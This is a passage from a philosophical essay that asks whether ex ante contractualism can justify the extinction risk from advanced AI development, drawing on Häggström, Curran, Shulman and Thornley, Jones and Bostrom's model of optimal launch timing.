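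Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for such an injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each person who is hurt, or they could give all ten million people fifty cents each and pay the injured nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million, and before anyone is hurt, both have an expected value of fifty cents for each person. If only prospects matter and people are neutral about risk, nobody has a reason to prefer the first scheme, and everyone has a reason to prefer the second if it pays a dollar instead of fifty cents. It would still be heartless to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

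The obvious reply is that people are not neutral about risk, which is why they buy insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would win over even cautious people. Those payments would total $100 billion. He points out that contractualists may not add up the cost across payers, so only each payer's share counts. But if a hundred million passengers split the bill, each would owe $1,000 instead of five cents and could object to that on their own behalf. The reply that people are cautious is therefore stronger than Endörfer allows, although people facing a one-in-a-million risk might accept far less than $10,000.

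Defenders of the ex ante view can also appeal to a duty to help people in need. Once the debris has fallen, Jeb is a known person with a certain loss, and Frick already requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable when someone carries it out. Endörfer replies that if the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is left much worse off than he needed to be. If it is as generous as full compensation, an ex post contractualist can rely on it too and permit air travel, because Jeb will not end up with a large loss. The ex ante view would then lose its main attraction, which was that it avoids the ex post view's excessive restrictions.

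An ex ante contractualist could accept the second half of the dilemma for lost arms and still keep the advantage for deaths, since no payment can compensate a victim who has died. Endörfer agrees that ex post contractualists must usually forbid an activity that is almost sure to kill someone, unless banning it would lead to more deaths, as it might with speeding ambulances. He is willing to accept much of this. He suggests that perhaps planners should keep flight paths away from homes, and governments should not set speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths. More than a million people die on the roads each year, so the second suggestion would mean very large changes to how people travel.

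Jeb knows what harmed him, but no court can identify which stroke patients would have lived if there had been less air pollution. A government therefore cannot compensate only the victims of pollution, though it can pay everyone who breathed the air or spend the money on health care for all of them. Compensating everyone exposed to the risk looks callous in Jeb's case, but it may be the only kind of compensation available for pollution.

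After a fatal crash, an insurer can at least support the dead driver's children. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so people would have to receive any compensation beforehand, while they were only at risk.

### Which differences from extinction count

An ex ante contractualist may treat AI extinction differently from traffic or pollution if it exposes each person to a larger risk, measured in the same unit. It also matters what each person gains in return, and whether a safer option would bring them similar benefits. Another consideration is whether people can refuse the risk. People can avoid a vaccine's danger by declining it, but those who distrust AI cannot opt out of the risk of extinction. Most people cannot escape polluted air either, so this difference separates extinction from vaccination more than from pollution. No one could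 be compensated after extinction, which matters to the extent that compensation would have improved people's prospects, but compensation for a person's own death mostly would not.

An ex ante contractualist cannot count the total number of deaths or the near certainty that a diffuse risk will kill somebody. As with Steuwer's Wheel and Gas, people have equally strong complaints against a year of traffic and against a 1-in-7,000 chance of extinction in that year, if each person would lose as much by dying in either case and benefits equally from the activity that creates the risk. Everyone dying together matters only if it makes the loss worse for each person.

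## The argument that AI extinction risk is too large for each person to be discounted

An ex ante contractualist who objects to AI development has to base the objection on what each person risks. The argument has five steps:

1. Developing advanced AI creates a probability p that everyone will die.
2. Each person therefore has a probability p of dying in this way.
3. If p is a few percent, each person has a serious complaint against the development.
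4. Nobody has an equally strong complaint against stopping, because people would give up only some income and convenience.
5. Anyone can therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits the development.

In the first step, p is the difference that AI development as a whole makes to the chance of extinction. A single company's decision may make a much smaller difference, which raises a separate problem.

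The second step holds because the risk is fully correlated, but it needs a small correction for age. A ninety-year-old may well die of something else before any catastrophe, so their risk is lower than p, and they have fewer years to lose. Children and young adults therefore have the strongest complaints.

The third step can draw on the case of Frick's miners, in which the safety work would have cut each miner's risk of a fatal accident by two percentage points. Most people would call that a real benefit, although it is much less than Jones stood to gain. A 5% risk of extinction is two and a half times as large as that reduction.

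The fourth step is the easiest to attack, because it has to be true of every person. One person with a stronger complaint against stopping would defeat the argument, and someone with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure could have one. But if people would lose only income and convenience, it doesn't matter how many of them there are, because contractualists don't add up small losses, just as they don't add up the annoyance of football viewers. The fifth step then follows from Scanlon's test, since those who want the technology would be insisting on avoiding a smaller burden even though someone else would then bear a greater one.

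### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion without relying on contractualism. He imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead is starting to open, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger obviously ought to refuse. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by almost five months on average. The jump would be worth the five minutes saved only if the risk were below about one in four million.

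Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from AI, the possible gains and losses are both vastly greater, and Altman has not asked the people he may be endangering. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

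An ex ante contractualist could not agree about the gains and losses. Each person in the taxi could lose their life, as could each person in an AI catastrophe, so nobody's complaint is stronger because eight billion people would die instead of four. But each person might gain much more from AI than five minutes, which makes the risk easier to justify to them. If the probability is the same, the greater stakes therefore make Altman's position better than the driver's for a contractualist.

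OpenAI has since released GPT-5. Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that the release was permissible, just as a drunk driver's safe arrival doesn't show that it was permissible to drive.

Häggström gives an example from 1945, when American physicists were preparing the first nuclear test. Three of them studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely but were not certain, and the test went ahead that July. Their report, dated 1946, still called further work on the question "highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. If complaints depend on the evidence available at the time, people could still have objected to the test, but the strength of their objection would depend on how likely the disaster was given the physicists' evidence.

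### How large the probability has to be

The taxi case suggests that the risk a person should accept depends on the benefit, so we need a way to compare a chance of death with lost income. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses American policymakers' value of roughly $10 million per life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. The table applies the same rate to other probabilities.

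| Probability of extinction | Value to each person of avoiding it | Average number of deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | 400 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 | 8,000 |

AI would have to be worth half a million dollars to each person to justify a 5% risk of extinction. Better software and a modest pay rise are worth far less, so the argument succeeds if these are all that people would give up. It might fail if AI made everyone several times richer for the rest of their lives.

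At a 0.1% risk, the answer depends on economic facts such as how much a person expects to gain from AI. Someone who expects it to raise their income by $1,000 a year for twenty years would lose more if development stopped than if it continued. Still, societies make sacrifices to avoid risks of about this size. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. That was less than $4,000 a person, but the $10 million figure would have justified $30,000.

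At a risk of one in a million, each person's complaint is worth only ten dollars, and the benefits of almost any useful technology would outweigh it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for concern about a lethal risk are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He stresses that these are the risks people accept, not necessarily the ones they ought to accept. A 0.1% risk is ten times the highest of these figures.

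The dollar values are only a rough guide. They come mainly from how people trade money against small risks, and many people would want far more than $500,000 to accept a risk of death as large as one in twenty. Contractualists also compare well-being rather than money. A poor person's complaint about dying is not weaker just because she can pay less to prevent it, and extra income might do more for her than for someone rich.

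Some lawyers have tried to argue for reducing the risk without estimating p. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. They note that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero.

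For an ex ante contractualist, a nonzero probability of extinction from AI is not enough to justify precaution. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. Many experts take the danger from AI seriously, which is a better reason for precaution. But a contractualist who wants to forbid AI development, rather than just require safeguards, still needs at least a rough estimate of the risk.

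### One person and eight billion

Suppose a medical experiment exposes one person to a 1% chance of death, while an AI project exposes all eight billion people to a 1% chance of human extinction. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 in the experiment and 80 million in the AI project. Yet if the alternative in each case is to do nothing, the person in the experiment has as strong a complaint as each person exposed to the AI project. The complaints are serious because 1% is a large risk for anyone to face. The number of people who face the risk doesn't affect how much it is discounted for being small.

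Contractualists leave out the number of deaths because no single person would suffer all eight billion, and they refuse to add up headaches for the same reason. The 80 million is also only an average, like the fifty lives that Arthur expects to save. Hansson argues that averages are a good guide when similar decisions come up often enough for luck to even out, as with rules about seat belts. Extinction could happen only once, so there would be no later decisions to even it out.

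In the simplest version of the AI case, the number of people at risk makes no difference, even to someone who adds up gains and losses across people. Suppose that everyone faces a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and that AI is worth $20 to each person. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $10 per person, half the benefit. Across eight billion people, the expected loss is $80 billion and the benefit is $160 billion, so the ratio is the same. Häggström calls the 8,000 expected deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he will not condemn the risk on this calculation alone, because he distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

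The number of people at risk matters more when people do not share the risks and benefits equally, and ignoring it can then protect a person who faces a large risk. In one of Hansson's cases, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman would kill 0.9 people on average, and releasing the gas would kill ten. Hansson thinks a rational person might still release the gas, to avoid treating the repairman unfairly. The ex ante contractualist would too, because the repairman's complaint is 900 times as strong as any neighbour's.

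The same reasoning gives a much worse answer when the other group is all of humanity. Suppose a government must choose between two projects with the same benefits. Project A gives one man, Tom, a 1% chance of death and endangers nobody else. Project B carries a 1% chance that everyone, including Tom, will die. Tom's risk is the same either way, so he has no complaint against A, but everyone else has a complaint against B. The ex ante contractualist sensibly chooses A.

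If the extinction risk in Project B were reduced to 0.4%, Tom's risk of death would be 0.6 percentage points higher under Project A than under B, while everyone else's would be 0.4 points higher under B than under A. Tom would have the strongest complaint, so the ex ante contractualist would choose B, even though its expected death toll is 32 million and A's is 0.01. This is a defect in the view, because it is hard to believe that a government should put the human species at risk to spare one man a slightly larger risk. Frick could avoid this conclusion only by appealing to the total loss of life, a consideration from outside contractualism.

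The defect does not undermine the argument against a large AI risk, since that argument does not depend on the number of people. But ex ante contractualism is a poor safeguard against smaller extinction risks, because one person with a strong enough complaint on the other side can outweigh everyone else.

### Asking for permission

Häggström's driver asks his passengers, and if one of them said no, he clearly shouldn't jump. Scanlon's test does not require anyone to ask, so a company could pass it without consulting anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people as having authorised the principles that they could not reasonably reject, but this means that they have reason to accept those principles, whether or not they have agreed to them. Actual consent may still matter to a contractualist, because someone who freely accepts a risk has less to complain about afterwards.

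Medicine takes actual consent most seriously. A single patient can veto some treatments even if many other people want them to go ahead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. Häggström considers extending this rule to engineering projects and presents a dilemma from Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people. If they do not, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

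In Hansson's everyday examples, you could stop him from driving in your town, and he could stop you from heating your house with coal, and so on until everyone had blocked everyone else. Allowing vetoes only against large risks of extinction would still permit driving and coal heating. But among eight billion people, somebody would certainly use the veto, so it would in effect ban any AI development that carried a risk of that size. Someone who already accepts the five-step argument may not mind that, but for anyone else, a rule that lets one person decide for all the others needs a further defence.

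The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out another approach, drawing on Hansson's later work, in which each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but other considerations can override that right. A risk may be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to drive. AI is different because a few companies would endanger billions of people who don't impose a comparable risk on them. Any advantage to those people would therefore have to come from the benefits of the technology.

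People also disagree about how much risk such benefits would justify. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept for AI development to continue, and puts his own at 2%. Hansson sees a general difficulty for theories based on hypothetical agreement. If people follow different rules about risk, they may never agree, and if they all follow the same rule, the rule, not their agreement, settles the question. Ex ante contractualists are open to this criticism, since they usually measure everyone's complaint by expected well-being. They can reply that one person's unusual boldness or anxiety should not decide what everybody else has to accept, but they still have to explain why a cautious person should accept a rule that ignores caution.

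Häggström's answer to the dilemma is democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition met. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal for personal data, in which assemblies would give or refuse consent to its use, partly because different users' data are often interlinked. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, so nobody can accept it for themselves alone.

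A vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a company, but the people who were outvoted would still run the risk. The majority's approval would not weaken their complaints, because they would be just as likely to die and would have just as much to lose. The best contractualist case for voting is that people disagree about both the danger and the benefits, and each has reason to want a fair way to settle the disagreement. Elections in the United States, where Häggström says the leading AI companies are based, would not be fair to the rest of the world, which could not vote in them, and children everywhere would have no vote although they have the most years to lose.

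Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race towards AI systems far more capable than humans. If they voted to slow it, the losing side would be people who wanted the technology sooner, and their complaint would be that they had to wait for its benefits or do without them.

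## Whether the discount returns when each decision changes the risk only slightly

The five-step argument used the total risk from AI development, but companies and governments make separate decisions that each contribute to it. A company decides whether to train a particular model, release it or give it access to the internet, and a government decides whether to pass a particular law. The marginal risk, which is the change that one decision makes to the probability of catastrophe, may be much smaller than the total. Suppose AI development carries a 5% risk of extinction in total, divided equally among a number of decisions. The table uses the same value of $10 million per life as before.

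| Number of decisions | Approximate risk added by each | Value to each person of avoiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $500,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | $50,000 |
| 100 | 0.05% | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | $500 |

With a thousand decisions, each one adds a risk of about one in 20,000. A company could accept that 5% is far too much to impose on anybody and still defend its own release. If the release does not go ahead, somebody will probably lose more than $500, perhaps an engineer who misses a bonus. In a pairwise comparison, the engineer's complaint would outweigh that of each other person alive.

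### A dying patient or a small risk to millions

The best support for the company comes from cases that Curran devised to ask what contractualists owe to people in the distant future. In Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and an inexpensive pill would remove that risk. Arthur (here a patient, not the philanthropist) already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is almost certain to cure him. There is only enough money to give everyone at risk the pill or to treat Arthur. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average, but it would lower each recipient's risk of death by only one in 20,000, the same amount that each of the thousand AI decisions adds. Arthur's complaint is therefore about 20,000 times as strong as any recipient's, so the ex ante contractualist treats Arthur.

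If each person's risk is independent, about 5,000 people will almost certainly die without the pill. An ex post contractualist can weigh their deaths against Arthur's and hand out the pill. Curran then changes the case so that either all 100 million people develop the disease or nobody does. In this version, as in Gas, ex post complaints are as weak as ex ante ones, so someone who dislikes the ex ante answer about AI extinction cannot avoid it just by switching to the ex post view.

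An everyday example in the 2025 article makes the answer easier to accept. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Nobody else can help, and if he crosses he runs a very small risk of being hit and killed by a car. Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross. If Harry must take a tiny risk to save the child, it is hard to see how he could insist that a stranger go without treatment to lower Harry's risk by one in 20,000. The example also counts against partial aggregation, which lets complaints add up only when they are close enough in strength to the complaint on the other side.

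The risk from AI may not be tiny, but Curran argues that the benefit of an intervention to a person depends on how much it changes their risk, not on how high the risk was to begin with. Someone whose risk falls from 5% to 4.995% gains no more than someone whose risk falls from 0.005% to zero. Curran allows that contractualists might give extra weight to people whose prospects are already poor, which would strengthen complaints about a high risk. But the extra weight would have to be enormous to make up for a factor of 20,000.

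The same reasoning applies to ordinary government decisions. In Natural Disaster, a volcano has a 0.05% risk of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money would pay for treatment that Donald, a patient in a faraway city, needs to survive. Most people would expect a government to fund the engineering project. But Donald's complaint is 2,000 times as strong as any resident's, so contractualists must favor treating him, which Curran admits is hard for a contractualist to accept.

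Curran suggests that ex post contractualists could justify whole programmes of disaster prevention, even where they could not justify a single project on its own. Suppose you can either save one life or take one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery, where the winning ticket saves 100,000 people. If you take the ticket, you will almost certainly save nobody. In Grand Lottery, you can either save X lives or take one ticket in each of X separate lotteries of this kind. If X is 1,000, the chance of at least one win is 63%, and if X is 3,000 it is 95%. The people whom a win would save then have complaints of nearly full strength. A national programme against floods, earthquakes and eruptions is like Grand Lottery, although each project in it is like a single ticket.

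An ex ante contractualist can use only part of this idea. If each project protects a different town, only the project in a resident's own town improves that resident's prospects, so the other projects don't strengthen the resident's complaint. But if every project protects the same people, a variant Curran mentions in a footnote, each project improves everyone's prospects. AI releases are like this variant because every dangerous release endangers everybody.

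Curran argues that a programme against catastrophes in the far future would need an impractical number of projects, because each one changes the probability so little. Curran also distinguishes between reasons why the probabilities are low. Engineers know how to make buildings that survive earthquakes, but not whether an earthquake will come, so the chance that their work saves lives grows with time. If the volcano's 0.05% were a yearly risk, the chance of an eruption within a thousand years would be about 39%. A project whose effect on the distant future is guesswork does not become more likely to succeed as time passes. A company that declines to release a dangerous system is more like the engineers, since it can be fairly sure of removing that system's contribution to the risk, unless somebody else builds the same system.

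Curran does not treat these arguments as decisive against caring about catastrophe. Curran ends the article by suggesting that perhaps no moral theory can both forbid letting one man die to spare a trainload of passengers a delay and permit people to spend money on catastrophic risks.

### From refusing aid to imposing a risk

*If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies similar reasoning to charity. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, and helping Amy would save half a life, but the post concludes that an ex ante contractualist should probably help Amy. It then argues that providing bed nets is roughly like helping Amy, while work on existential risk gives each person a much smaller benefit.

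According to the post, a common assumption is that such work might reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. If this means a fall of 0.01 percentage points, it is a thirtieth of the 0.3-point benefit that a bed net might give its recipient, on the estimate quoted earlier. The post concedes that work on AI would take priority if the danger were high enough and the work effective enough. On these figures, the work would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.3 points.

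Both Curran and the post discuss aid, mostly to people who do not exist yet. Some of their reasons are weaker when the people at risk are already alive. The post's point that any particular future person is unlikely to exist does not apply to the eight billion people an AI company may endanger. Curran's doubts about controlling the far future also matter less when a company is deciding what to release this year. Curran's article is explicitly about beneficence, so it leaves open whether people have selfish reasons to want protection from a catastrophe.

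The discount also applies to imposed risks. Curran imagines a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from falling aircraft. A theory that forbade the flight path, however small the risk, would be too cautious for anyone to live by. If a passenger's saved time can outweigh the islander's risk, an engineer's bonus can outweigh a risk of one in 20,000.

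The complaint on the other side is often weaker in the AI case. Arthur, Donald and Amy are in grave danger, and small complaints lose to theirs because theirs are so strong. If the money for the pill would otherwise buy everyone a slightly better phone, the 100 million people could have the pill. Few people will die because an AI company postpones a new model by six months. But to justify releasing it on time, the company needs only one person who would lose more than $500 from the delay, and it can nearly always find one. Giving extra weight to imposed harms would not solve the problem. Even if a contractualist counted them ten times as heavily, the company would only need someone who would lose more than $5,000.

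### Principles that cover every release

Contractualists have a better answer to the company, because Scanlon's test applies to principles. A principle that lets a company release any system adding no more than one in 20,000 to the risk of extinction would permit all thousand releases. People have to judge it by how they would fare if companies generally acted on it, and each person would then face a 5% risk.

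Even those who gain from the releases would have reason to reject this principle. Suppose each of the thousand releases earns a different person $10,000 and costs everybody $500 in added risk. Each release passes when judged alone, because the $10,000 gain is larger than anyone's $500 loss. But after all thousand, everyone has run a risk that it would have been worth $500,000 to avoid, while each winner has gained only $10,000 and everyone else has gained nothing.

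Häggström makes a similar point about limits on acceptable risk. If OpenAI would accept a 2% risk of extinction from GPT-5, the figure that Aaronson gave as his own limit for AI development, it could accept another 2% for GPT-6, and its competitors could do the same for their models. If each release has a probability p of causing extinction, the probability that at least one of n releases does so is:

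total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the total risk passes one half at the 35th release, reaching about 51%. The formula assumes that p stays at 2% no matter how many releases people have survived. Models built in similar ways may share the same faults, so surviving the first ten releases would be some evidence that the next is safe. But later models are more capable and could each add more than 2%. Although the exact total is uncertain, limiting the risk of each release separately does not limit the total.

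A company may answer that its restraint would achieve nothing. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system next month, releasing one today brings the danger forward by only a month. The release might even reduce the risk if the company is more careful than its rival. This may be true, but if ten companies each expect the other nine to go ahead, all ten can make the same argument. A principle that permits a release whenever someone else would do the same permits all ten releases, and people can reject it for the same reason as before.

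The harder case is a company that would stop if the others did, but knows that they won't. This case raises a version of the ideal world objection, which is that a principle can be excellent if everybody accepts it but very bad to follow if few people do. If only the most careful developer stops, the others may build the same systems with fewer precautions. The philosopher Aaron Salomon argued that contractualists should meet this objection by judging the maxim, or personal rule, on which someone acts, instead of judging acts through general principles. He also rejected judging each act directly, but *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?* argues that his proposal does not fully solve the problem he had raised for that approach.

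The dispute matters here because a contractualist who judged each act by its own effects would again be considering the marginal risk of one in 20,000. A contractualist can keep principles and still allow for uncooperative rivals by writing the rivals into the principle. Such a principle might permit a company to continue while others do, provided that it takes the best available precautions and supports a binding limit on everyone. That would excuse a careful company in a race it cannot stop, but not one that lobbies against the limit.

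### Judging acts whole or in stages

The example of the thousand releases is uncomfortable for ex ante contractualists because some of their best arguments treat a large act as a series of small ones. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, and that many such interactions may make up an interaction with a group. Frick similarly argues that vaccinating a million children amounts to a million cases like Ann's. If a series of permissible acts is always permissible as a whole, then a programme of a thousand permissible releases should be permissible too.

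But Hare's argument is about doing what is best for everybody in expectation, whereas each release in the example leaves nearly everybody slightly worse off and passes only because one other person would lose more without it. As with car journeys, the same people bear the losses each time, while the gains go to different people. If the gains went to everybody, splitting up the programme would make no difference. For example, if each release cost each person $500 in added risk and brought each person $600 in benefits, a thousand releases would be worth having, just as one would.

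Frick requires every stage of a policy to be justifiable, which lets him agree with Kamm about the ambulance. This requirement can rule out a policy that is justifiable as a whole, but it does not imply that a policy is permissible whenever each of its stages is. A company therefore cannot use it to defend a release that is justifiable only when considered on its own.

Kerah Gordon-Solmon has also written about how contractualists should handle conflicts involving substantial risks and benefits. Queen's University describes the proposed solution as drawing out the core thoughts behind contractualism. One core thought in Scanlon's theory is that people should be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. Suppose a company tells someone that its own release added only one in 20,000 to her risk. She can ask why she should accept this excuse from a thousand companies, and the company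 cannot answer her by citing only its own release.

However, judging whole programmes can make useless measures seem justified, a problem Curran raises against the justification of disaster prevention. Suppose a set of flood defences and evacuation plans is almost certain to save lives. If the government adds a warning siren that nobody can hear, the enlarged programme is still almost certain to save lives, so it still seems justified. The same is true of any useless measure that does not undo the programme's benefits or take money from people with equally strong complaints. An AI company could similarly bundle a reckless release with valuable medical research and defend the two together.

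Contractualists can easily deal with the siren by comparing the programme with the same programme minus the siren, because taxpayers have a small complaint against paying for it and nobody has a complaint against dropping it. Reckless releases are harder to deal with, because dropping any one of a thousand lowers each person's risk by only one in 20,000, and the person who profits from that release will object more strongly.

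It is therefore better to compare rules that cover all the releases at once. One rule might permit every release, and another only those that pass a demanding safety test. If the stricter rule would allow the medical research but stop most of the dangerous releases, people can reject the looser one by pointing to the whole difference in risk between them. Comparing rules also prevents a company from defending AI by appeal to the benefits of technology in general. People could have had vaccines and electric light, which have been worth their risks, without permitting reckless AI releases.

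People can still disagree about which rules are realistic alternatives. A company will say that no regulator could tell the dangerous releases from the safe ones in advance. If that is true, the choice is between permitting nearly all releases and permitting very few, and the total benefits of AI matter much more.

### What each person would pay for safety

A small reduction in risk can be worth paying for if it is cheap enough. If a tax of $1,000 per person cut everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, each typical taxpayer would gain $9,000 on net, because the reduction is worth $10,000 at $10 million per life. This calculation doesn't add up costs or benefits across people, so it satisfies the individualist restriction.

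The tax has to be compulsory, or at least general. If one American out of 330 million paid $1,000 voluntarily, the reduction in their own risk would be worth a tiny fraction of a cent. Every taxpayer therefore has the same excuse as the AI company, that a single contribution makes no noticeable difference. But each taxpayer is better off under a principle that makes everyone pay than under one that lets everyone refuse.

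In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate what spending on prevention might be worth to the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because some people might survive a catastrophe, the minimum reduction in each American's risk of death would be smaller, at 0.055 percentage points.

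That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value the reduction at $646 billion, using $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discounting heavily because the benefits come later than the costs. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting future generations or people in other countries. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

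A contractualist has to ask how each person would do, because some people could lose even if the total benefit is large. An equal tax to raise $400 billion would take about $1,200 from each American, and the benefit to Americans now alive averages a little under $1,600. An 85-year-old has fewer years to protect and might well lose by paying $1,200, and so might someone who would have to go without necessities to pay it. A tax that varied with age and income could avoid this. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 points, the average benefit would be nearly $8,000, and an equal tax would leave far fewer people worse off.

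The result is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because most of the money would go on protection against pandemics and only up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. But even the full $10 billion is just $30 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would be worth it to a typical person if it lowered their risk of death by three in a million.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers spending on AI risk alone. It models one representative person who divides income between consumption and safety and gives no weight to future generations. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, which lowers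 the risk to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model ten million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1%, mostly runs where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look far too high, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. Lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating how much the risk falls, but only one year's cost when calculating what people give up. On the baseline assumptions, even the first dollar of spending would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so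 the typical person would do better to spend nothing.

With a 5% risk and the same assumptions about effectiveness, spending can be worthwhile. Spending a year's GDP over the decade would remove 1.25 percentage points of risk, which is worth $125,000 to each person and costs each $85,000. Whether a safety tax benefits each payer therefore depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and nobody has a good measure of that. Cheap measures that have hardly been tried may remove far more risk per dollar than Jones assumes, and a contractualist could support those without supporting a 15.8% tax.

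Even a good safety tax does not fully answer the argument from Chancy Treatment. The government could spend the same money on patients like Arthur, whose complaint is a thousand times as strong as a complaint about 0.1 percentage points of risk. The calculations show only that people may do better by paying for safety than by keeping the money for themselves. That is enough to justify the tax if they would otherwise spend the money on holidays and cars. Anyone who objects that the money should go to dying patients first must also object to people spending it on holidays and cars.

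## Whether each person's expected gain from AI can justify the risk

Patients like Arthur compete with AI safety for money, but they may also have the most to gain from AI. One assumption in the five-step argument against developing AI was that people would give up only income and convenience if development stopped. If AI could cure diseases that will otherwise kill some of them, those people would have a much stronger complaint against stopping, perhaps stronger than anyone's complaint about extinction.

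Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, makes such a case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. His answer is often quite soon, even at a high risk of extinction.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than the Russian roulette some critics invoke. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it will bring many years of better health. Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will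 die within decades. He expects superintelligence to speed up medical progress so much that we could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, and stays there, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when:

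x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Launching therefore raises average life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which success raises the average from 40 years to 60. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

A small risk needs only a small benefit to offset it. At a 5% risk, the average person loses two of their remaining 40 years in expectation, so AI would make up the loss if success added a little over two years to their life. A newborn with 80 years left would need just over four. This calculation is a bigger problem for the five-step argument than the 97% figure, because it doesn't depend on believing in 1,400-year lives. But the extra years count only if ordinary medicine would not have provided them.

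### How long to wait

Choosing between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. The risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. The wait that gives the highest average life expectancy is:

wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ (2.5%) and m₁ (0.07%) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

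Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current value each year. The best wait is 8.8 years, by which time the risk is 32%. Waiting that long raises average life expectancy from 700 years to 774, although about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. Waiting another year would raise the chance of surviving the launch from about 68% to just under 70%, a relative improvement of 2.3%. This doesn't make up for the average person's 2.5% chance of dying during that year.

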